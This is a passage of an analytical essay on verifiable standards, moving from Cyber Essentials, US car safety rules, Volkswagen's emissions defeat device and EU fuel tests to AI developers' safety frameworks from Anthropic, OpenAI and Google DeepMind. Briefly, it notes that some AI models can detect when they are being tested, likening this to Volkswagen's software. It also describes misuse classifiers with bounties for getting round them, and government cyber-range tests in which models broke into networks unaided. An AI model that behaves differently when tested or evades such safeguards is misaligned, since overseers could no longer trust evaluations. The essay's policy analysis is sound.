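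Evidence on actual losses is harder to interpret. The British government promotes the scheme by saying that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without them. This comparison comes from insurance data rather than an experiment, and a firm that chooses certification probably also trains its staff and keeps better backups. Certified workplaces in the American injury study were already safer before certification, and organisations certified under this scheme were likely already more secure. Differences like these would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, but the figure can't show how much of it the controls caused. The government's impact evaluation relied largely on asking organisations about the scheme, so it is better evidence of their confidence in it than of a fall in successful attacks.

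No more than about 1% of UK businesses hold a current certificate, although the basic one costs a small firm only a few hundred pounds. If risk were spread evenly across businesses and the controls removed 90% of a certified firm's risk, certification at current uptake would remove at most about 0.9% of the total risk. Firms without a certificate may still use some of the controls, so the controls are probably more widespread than certification.

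The low price on its own gives a firm little reason to apply. The owner of a small company may think an attack unlikely, and much of the harm from stolen data falls on customers. A certificate could win business, but only if customers know what it means and ask for it. As long as few suppliers have one, a customer who insists on it has fewer firms to choose from. Most customers therefore don't insist, so most suppliers don't apply.

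A large buyer can break this circle by refusing to deal with uncertified suppliers. Since 2014 the British government has required Cyber Essentials for some central government contracts, including certain contracts that involve personal information. A firm that wants such a contract needs the certificate, even if its owner isn't worried about hackers. But the rule does not affect a bakery or a law firm that never sells to the government.

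The American rule applies to every defence contractor that holds controlled information, so adoption was never the main problem there. If a contractor refuses to comply, it has to give up the work and the department loses a supplier, but the firm should then no longer hold the information that the standard protects. A British firm that declines Cyber Essentials can carry on trading with the same risks as before. The suspension of Phase II shows that a buyer that needs its suppliers can demand only as much as enough of them can afford. Five basic controls are much easier to require in a contract than 110, but they would probably not be enough to protect defence contractors against foreign intelligence services.

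## Cars: crash tests and emissions tests

Every company that sells new cars in the United States has to meet federal safety standards, whereas a British firm can ignore Cyber Essentials if it never sells to the government. Congress set up the US system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, after the industry's voluntary standards proved inadequate. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test them. A company that issues a false certificate risks a fine and has to recall or repair the vehicles.

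The Act required every standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. The U.S. Code's *Standards* (2009) section keeps all three conditions in nearly the same words. The third condition legally requires standards to be checkable, and manufacturers soon used it to challenge standards in court.

### Airbags and the test dummy

In the early 1970s NHTSA amended its Standard 208 to require passive restraints, which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. In practice this meant airbags. Cars would have to crash into a fixed barrier at 30 mph while instruments in a dummy measured the forces on its head and chest. By August 1975 they would also have to pass angled, side and rollover tests. Most of the large carmakers sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth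 Circuit applied each of the three conditions to the rule.

The court rejected the carmakers' argument that a standard was practicable only if the necessary devices were ready to install, because Congress had wanted to push the industry into developing new technology. NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but it could make companies spend more on safety research than they would have chosen to. It also had to consider different types of car. A soft-top convertible could never pass the rollover test, so the court told NHTSA to reconsider its treatment of convertibles and sports cars.

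On the need for safety, the carmakers argued that seat belts protected people better than airbags. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 mph. But only 20 to 30% of Americans used their lap belts, and 1 to 5% used both lap and shoulder belts. Forecasts in the court record put maximum belt use at 60%, even with laws or devices to encourage it. The court left this judgement to NHTSA. Belt use had reached 86% by 2012, far above the forecasts.

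The court found that the rule's test was not objective. It held that an objective test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that instruments rather than opinions must decide the outcome. This is close to the definition of a verifiable criterion. NHTSA's dummy did not meet it because the dummy's specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and allowed large differences in the chest. The same car could therefore pass with one dummy and fail with another, even if both met the specification.

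NHTSA had called the dummy the best available. It promised not to penalise a manufacturer that had tested properly if the dummies explained the difference between the manufacturer's results and NHTSA's. The court rejected this promise because NHTSA would have to judge whether the tests were proper and whether the dummies explained the difference. The court struck out the dummy specification and delayed the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had written a better specification.

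Judge Miller, dissenting in part, thought that "objective" should mean only "measurable", and that manufacturers could help develop the test as well as the airbag. Miller feared that the ruling would delay a life-saving device indefinitely. Airbags took more than twenty years to become compulsory, but the dummy was not the main reason. NHTSA published a detailed specification for it in August 1973, about eight months after the ruling.

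### Truck brakes that worked in tests

The truck brake case shows how a vehicle can pass an objective test and still be dangerous. Standard 121 required trucks with air brakes to stop within a set distance without leaving their lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. It did not formally require an antilock system, but it set criteria for any that manufacturers chose to use. These systems use a small computer to release the brake when a wheel begins to lock. In practice, most manufacturers could meet the standard only with an antilock system and stronger front brakes. NHTSA first proposed a stopping distance of 217 feet from 60 mph. After repeated complaints from manufacturers, it raised this to 245, 258, 277 and finally 293 feet.

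Some trucks met the standard easily. Problems began when companies had to mass-produce the new brake systems, which required 40,000 new part numbers at one manufacturer. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some drivers disconnected warning lights that flashed constantly, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses. In spot checks, one trucking company found that 65% of the devices on its trailers malfunctioned, and General Motors found 59% out of operation. If the antilock system failed, the stronger front brakes could make a truck harder to control than an older truck.

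NHTSA had tested only three tractor-trailers with the new equipment, and it admitted in 1976 that it had done no compliance testing since the standard took effect more than a year earlier. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit accepted that trucks needed better brakes but struck down the 60 mph stopping distances, requiring NHTSA to show first that the systems were reliable in everyday use. The spot checks covered few vehicles and came partly from companies that opposed the standard, but NHTSA had collected almost no evidence to counter them.

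The court also distinguished objectivity from practicability. NHTSA measured stopping distances on a road surface with a specified amount of friction, which was objective because anyone who reproduced the surface would get the same result. But friction changes with time and use, so a manufacturer could never be sure that its track matched NHTSA's. To be sure of complying, it would have to build brakes that could pass on a much slicker surface. NHTSA replied that it allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface than the standard specified. The court wanted that allowance in the written rule so that manufacturers could rely on it.

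Small firms that turned a bare chassis into a dump truck or cement mixer could not afford to road-test every vehicle, and the rule named no other way to show that they had taken due care. The court told NHTSA to provide one. Levin (1978) explained in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer manufacturer, that the rest of the standard remained in force. NHTSA did not require antilock brakes on heavy trucks again until a 1995 rule.

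### The interlock and the wait for airbags

While carmakers prepared for airbags, NHTSA let them install a cheaper device instead. The ignition interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Most 1974 models had one. An inspector could easily check it by sitting down, leaving the belt off and turning the key.

Drivers hated the seat belt interlock. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and many owners disconnected the system. In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks. The interlock annoyed millions of voters every time they drove, and they could disable it in minutes. Segregated ballast also brought its buyers no financial benefit, but a shipowner paid for it once and could not easily remove it.

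Airbags took much longer. NHTSA's first proposal, in 1969, would have required them by January 1972. Before the Chrysler ruling, General Motors had planned to make passive protection standard on all its 1975 cars, but it sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. The government postponed the requirement several times and cancelled it in 1981. In 1983, the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary. A new rule then let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts, and in 1991 Congress ordered airbags for all new cars. That requirement took full effect for cars in September 1997, 22 years after the deadline in the rule that the Sixth Circuit reviewed.

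NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags directly saved 2,213 lives in 2012, when almost all cars had them. If every new car gets a device one year later than it could have, the country eventually loses about one year of the full benefit. By this rough calculation, a ten-year delay led to about 22,000 deaths and a 22-year delay to about 49,000. The second figure is too high because many cars had airbags well before 1997. Airbags might have saved more lives per year in the 1970s, when few people wore seat belts, but early designs might have worked less well and would have endangered some children.

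### How many lives the technology saved

Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, made the most detailed estimate of the overall effect. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), he calculated that improvements to cars, vans and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

The calculation works backwards from people who died. NHTSA had already measured the effect of each device by comparing crashes of cars built just before and just after a model received it. For drivers in head-on collisions with other vehicles, energy-absorbing steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, lap and shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42%, and airbags cut the deaths that still remained by 25.3%. Out of 1,000 such drivers who would have died in 1960 cars, 381 would still die with all three devices.

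Kahane worked backwards from this. If 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in modern cars, the equipment must have saved about 619 others. Nobody can identify those 619 people, and Kahane calls this step "a leap of faith". But the estimate rests on measured differences between similar cars, which is better evidence than a general fall in road deaths. It also avoids crediting cars with the benefits of better roads, less drunk driving and faster ambulances. Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. Safer vehicles and greater belt use cut the risk by 56%, and everything else cut the remaining risk by 57%.

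The main weakness is the comparison with an imaginary world without any of the devices. If deaths had kept climbing in that world, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, and some people would have driven less. Kahane acknowledges that such measures could have prevented some of the same deaths.

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half, whereas airbags account for 42,856, partly because they arrived so late. Requiring equipment may achieve little if people do not use it. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, and an inspector could confirm that they did. Yet the largest jump in lives saved, from about 4,800 a year to 11,300, came between 1984 and 1988, when states began to require people to wear belts, most of which had already been in the cars for years.

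### How much of this belongs to the standards

Kahane's total includes equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and some that no standard ever required. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to separate this voluntary installation from the effect of regulation for 1968 to 2019. For each rule, they found the share of cars that already had the equipment in the last model year before NHTSA formally proposed the rule, and treated that share as voluntary. If 30% of cars had it then and all cars had it later, they credited the standard with the other 70%.

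By this method, the standards account for 63% of the benefits, measured in money, and manufacturers' own choices for 37%. Total benefits were $17.3 trillion, including the value of avoiding death and lost quality of life, and costs were about $1 trillion. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over the same period, but that figure seems to include deaths prevented by manufacturers' voluntary choices. If the 63% applies to lives as well as money, the standards alone prevented about 540,000 deaths.

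Even that may be too many, because the method assumes that voluntary installation would have stayed at its level before the proposal. If it would have risen from 30% to 50% of cars without a rule, the standard accounts for installation in 50% of cars rather than 70%. There are also errors in the other direction. Simons and colleagues note that some equipment they counted as voluntary may not have met the later standard, and some companies probably installed devices early because they expected regulation. NHTSA is also evaluating its own work. But the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the standards would still look worthwhile if the true share were half as large.

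The overall road death rate would have been a poor measure of improvements in car safety. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*, it rose from 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015 to 1.19 in 2024, even as better-equipped cars replaced older ones.

### Crash ratings without a legal requirement

Published ratings are another way to make cars safer. NHTSA began publishing crash test results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, started its programme in 1995. IIHS tests go beyond the legal minimum. A car with a poor rating can still be sold, but buyers can see the rating.

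IIHS's *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that better performance in its front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, or about 1,900 a year. For each test, IIHS calculated how many people would have died if the share of vehicles on the road with a good rating had stayed where it was when the test began. It compared only vehicles with airbags and, in later years, only those that also had side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, so that it wouldn't count the benefits of those devices twice. The estimate is probably too high because it counts every improvement in performance, including any that carmakers would have made without the ratings.

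A rating programme doesn't need the manufacturer's agreement. IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, so a company with a weak design cannot protect itself by declining to take part. Responsible Care and Cyber Essentials, by contrast, could cover only firms that joined. A rating programme needs a product that testers can buy and a result that customers care about, and it would have been little use against discharges from tankers.

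Ratings also tempt companies to design for the test. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side. IIHS added a passenger-side test, which was a fairly easy fix because the gap in the original test was obvious.

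### Diesel cars that behaved differently on the road

Emissions tests had a similar weakness that was harder to see. In an official test, a technician drives a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. The conditions are nearly the same every time, which is what the Sixth Circuit meant by an objective test, but this also makes the test easy to recognise.

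Volkswagen exploited the predictability of emissions tests to cheat on them. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs and help to form smog. The equipment that removes them can increase fuel use, wear out or consume a fluid that the owner has to refill. During a test, the car follows a known speed pattern on rollers and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen wrote software that monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully when these readings matched a test and reduced them on the road. Under American law, such software is a defeat device.

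Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. They used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which was evidence that a diesel could meet it on the road.

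Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesels, it admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. The Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted pollutants at up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million vehicles worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a far larger settlement with owners and regulators.

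The criterion was as precise as ever, and any laboratory that repeated the test would have passed the cars again. More frequent inspections of the same kind would have found nothing. But the criterion was no longer valid, because passing was no longer good evidence of how much pollution people breathed. AI developers face a related problem, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

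### Fuel consumption in Europe

A test can also lose its validity without a defeat device. European manufacturers had to report each model's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions from a laboratory test, and from 2009 European law set binding targets for the average emissions of the cars they sold. ICCT compared the official figures with records from hundreds of thousands of drivers and found that real fuel consumption was about 9% higher than reported for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% higher for those sold in 2015.

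The gap between test results and fuel use on the road widened because of how cars were tested, not because drivers had suddenly become more wasteful. The test used gentle acceleration, and its rules let manufacturers choose favourable conditions. They could use a specially prepared car to measure air and rolling resistance, test at a warm temperature and start with a full battery. Much of this was legal, and companies had more reason to use every allowance as the targets tightened.

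Most of the official improvement in emissions did not happen on the road. Official emissions from new cars fell from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015, a drop of 29%. Adding each year's gap between official and real emissions gives real emissions of roughly 185 and 170 grams, a drop of only 8%.

### Testing on the road and recording real use

From September 2017, European governments required new models to go through a longer, more demanding laboratory test for fuel consumption and to pass an on-road test for nitrogen oxides. In the on-road test, the car drives in ordinary traffic in a city, on rural roads and on a motorway, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust, so software can't detect the test from a known speed pattern or a motionless steering wheel.

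No two drives are the same, so the new test is less repeatable than the old one. Regulators therefore set ranges for temperature, altitude, speed and the length of each part of the trip. They also wrote a margin into the rule. The limit for a diesel car was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but at first a car could emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, in the on-road test. Regulators later cut the multiple to 1.43. The margin was partly for measurement error and partly a concession to manufacturers, who needed time to redesign their engines. NHTSA had informally offered truck makers a similar allowance, but the European one was in the law.

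Even the generous first margin was a large improvement, because the ICCT had found in 2014 that a sample of modern diesels emitted on average about seven times the limit on the road. Roadside measurements later showed much lower emissions from diesels that had passed the on-road test. Older cars stayed in use, however, so city air improved more slowly than new cars did.

European law also requires new cars registered since 2021 to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use and how far they travel. Manufacturers and inspection centres pass the data to the authorities. The European Commission published the first results in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figures, and diesels about 18% more. These gaps are smaller than the 42% found under the old test, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier one came from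 drivers who chose to keep records.

The gap was far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Their real emissions were about 3.5 times the official figure. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, analysed later data from the European Environment Agency and found that the gap had widened. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about 135 grams per kilometre on average, nearly five times the official 28.

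The main cause was the official formula's assumption about how much of the distance people drive on electricity, not the laboratory measurement. For the 2023 cars the formula assumed about 84%, but Transport & Environment put the real share at 27%. Many owners, especially those with company cars and free fuel, rarely plug them in. Even if the laboratory measures a car's consumption perfectly in each mode, the total will be wrong if the assumed share is wrong.

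The recorded data allowed regulators to correct the formula. Since 2025, the formula has assumed a lower electric share for newly approved models, and a further reduction is due from 2027. Manufacturers have lobbied against the second reduction because it would make their targets harder to meet. Regulators do not yet use the data to judge whether an individual manufacturer meets its target. Doing so would give manufacturers a reason to sell hybrids to people who charge them, but it would also make manufacturers liable for their customers' choices.

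## AI companies' own safety frameworks

Unlike carmakers, who have to pass a regulator's tests, AI developers have mostly written their own rules for dangerous models and judged for themselves whether they were following them. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted something similar. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and published reasons for the changes, so outsiders can see how a voluntary standard changed as it became harder to keep.

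### How the 2023 policy worked

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had two sets of safeguards. One protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. The other governed how people could use the model.

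| Level | What the model can do | Protection of the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, a channel for reporting problems |
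| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself without help | Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense | Expert testers try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

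Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It judged misuse against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. For self-copying, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50% of a published list of tasks. The task list was close to a verifiable criterion, since another laboratory with access to the model could have run the same tasks. The misuse threshold was much less definite, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about the threats.

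Anthropic promised to test a model whenever its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that just missed the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still need about 1.5 times as much to become dangerous.

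When a test gave a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if the next level's security was ready. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a better one but had to update the policy before resuming training. If the danger was real, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

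Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. But the commitment was still a self-declaration, and no outsider had a right to inspect anything. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reported to the board each quarter, and the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

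### What the commitment produced

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but its policy required them even when the need was uncertain. Anthropic says the safeguards include classifiers, which are AI systems that read what users type and what the model writes, and block help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers target extended help with a whole project rather than single facts such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers.

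Anthropic protects its model weights with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to them. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic might have built some of these safeguards anyway, since a bioweapon made with Claude's help would badly damage its business. But Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making safeguards a condition of launching a model, and the timing supports this. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the safeguards for future models, when its latest model did not require them. Some other developers later introduced similar classifiers. This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary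 framework changed what companies did. The framework's effect on harm is much less certain. Anthropic's tests before release suggested that the classifiers substantially reduced successful attacks on the safeguards, but nobody knows how many people would otherwise have used Claude to make a weapon.

### How the terms changed before they applied

Anthropic loosened several requirements before releasing Claude Opus 4. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some small violations, listed in its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that these violations had created minimal risk at most.

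The new version extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. Both arguments are plausible, and the new tests may have been more valid. But the new version contained fewer numbers that anyone could check. Anthropic could report a three-day delay under the old policy only because that policy had set a deadline.

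Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the general commitment to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that the policy still did not define ASL-4 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's side correctly replied that the policy specified the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

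The most suspicious change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. It said that theft by a few skilled employees added little to the risk, because people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the public version of the model than to steal it. However, a criminal gang might steal a valuable model for other reasons, perhaps by hacking an employee's account, and the weights could then spread to anyone.

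Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met the old standard and found it too burdensome to maintain, or had never met it. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that day, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's policy required it to write a detailed case about the dangers of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend) once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with a version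 that dropped both the threshold and the requirement.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, but protection against theft by the most capable states is only a recommendation.

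Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would determine the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. One company's safeguards have a limited effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic's models account for 30% of attempts at dangerous misuse and its safeguards block 80% of those attempts. Total misuse would fall by 24%, but by only 12% if half of the blocked users succeeded with another company's model.

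Anthropic also gives other reasons. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but governments moved slowly and the evidence was too uncertain to persuade many people. Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND says that nobody can currently reach the security level needed to stop the most capable states.

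Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund mention another argument for the change. When crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause, a company has an incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed it.

Two new documents partly replace the pause. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic promises to grade itself on but does not promise to meet. By April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two of them. It had started some ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can track progress on such goals more easily than on a vague promise to improve security. But Anthropic chooses its own targets, as companies do under Responsible Care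 in the chemical industry, and starting a research project is much easier than making a model's weights hard to steal.

The second is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers publicly available models and some that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic must describe the dangers, test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

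### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. If it has such a model, or will soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it may pause in other situations but does not commit to it.

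If a competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily promise a delay. This could be useful even in a close race, because it covers improvements that a company can make without falling behind.

The meaning of "highly capable" has changed twice since February. Originally, a model had to be able to compress two years of past AI progress into one. Now either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI research tools must have plausibly helped to cause a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress. For example, if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

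In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet its threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and steady progress might just continue at the same pace. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. To check whether it had been met, an outsider would need detailed internal data, including an estimate of how much of any acceleration came from extra staff or computing power.

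The threshold also helps determine when an outside review is compulsory. A Risk Report needs one only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its leaders or the Trust decide whether the omissions matter. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

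### The critics' case

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and since 2024 the policy had let it relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same thresholds without equivalent ones. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would break. They still criticize Anthropic for mostly reporting on itself, and say it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

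This criticism is hard to answer with the argument about competitors, which explains why a company might refuse to stop work for a year while others continue, but not why Anthropic couldn't promise a minimum safety staff. That promise would be cheaper, and an auditor could check it by counting employees.

Others think the change makes the race worse. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies another reason to loosen their commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products could already do. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said that both companies cared more about beating their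 competitors than about safety.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision to drop the pause. The center's *AISN #86* (November 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they probably signed for different reasons. The number of signatures shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, but it is not evidence of how dangerous its models are compared with its competitors' models. Many of those competitors never made such a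 definite commitment to pause.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. People could disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-protected", but testers can attempt the tasks described. The requirement to halt is more definite than any response in Anthropic's current policy.

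However, OpenAI has not specified in its framework what a Critical standard requires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. Even for High models, OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" against misuse without committing to them.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less definite than the second about both its thresholds and the response to reaching them. In the second version, one threshold for AI research was a substantial acceleration of progress, such as a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The third version refers only to "historical rates". The second version also had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, which the third merged into one general definition. The third version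 lists safeguards that DeepMind may use. DeepMind previously promised to update its safety argument for a model after further testing, but now says that it may do so if it considers this necessary.

In 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, a Critical rating for cyber security under its framework, and outsiders could check whether the rating was justified. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test ran without OpenAI's safeguards or active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. But the network had no deliberate weaknesses, and an earlier OpenAI model had never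 succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported the rating.

It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI responded as its framework required. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, so any halt in development did not keep a second Critical model off the market. The release did not necessarily violate the 2025 wording, which allowed development to resume as soon as OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI both specifies the safeguards and judges whether they are adequate. An outsider can confirm that a model is dangerous enough to trigger the rule, but the rule contains no standard for judging the safeguards.

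### Grades for the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51%.

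The gap between typical and best practice was largest in governance, which includes audits and risk committees. The median score there was 20%, while a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Banks and nuclear plants have used such practices for decades, so most AI companies could improve without new research. In analysing and evaluating risk, even a company that combined the best practices would score only 28%. No company reached 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

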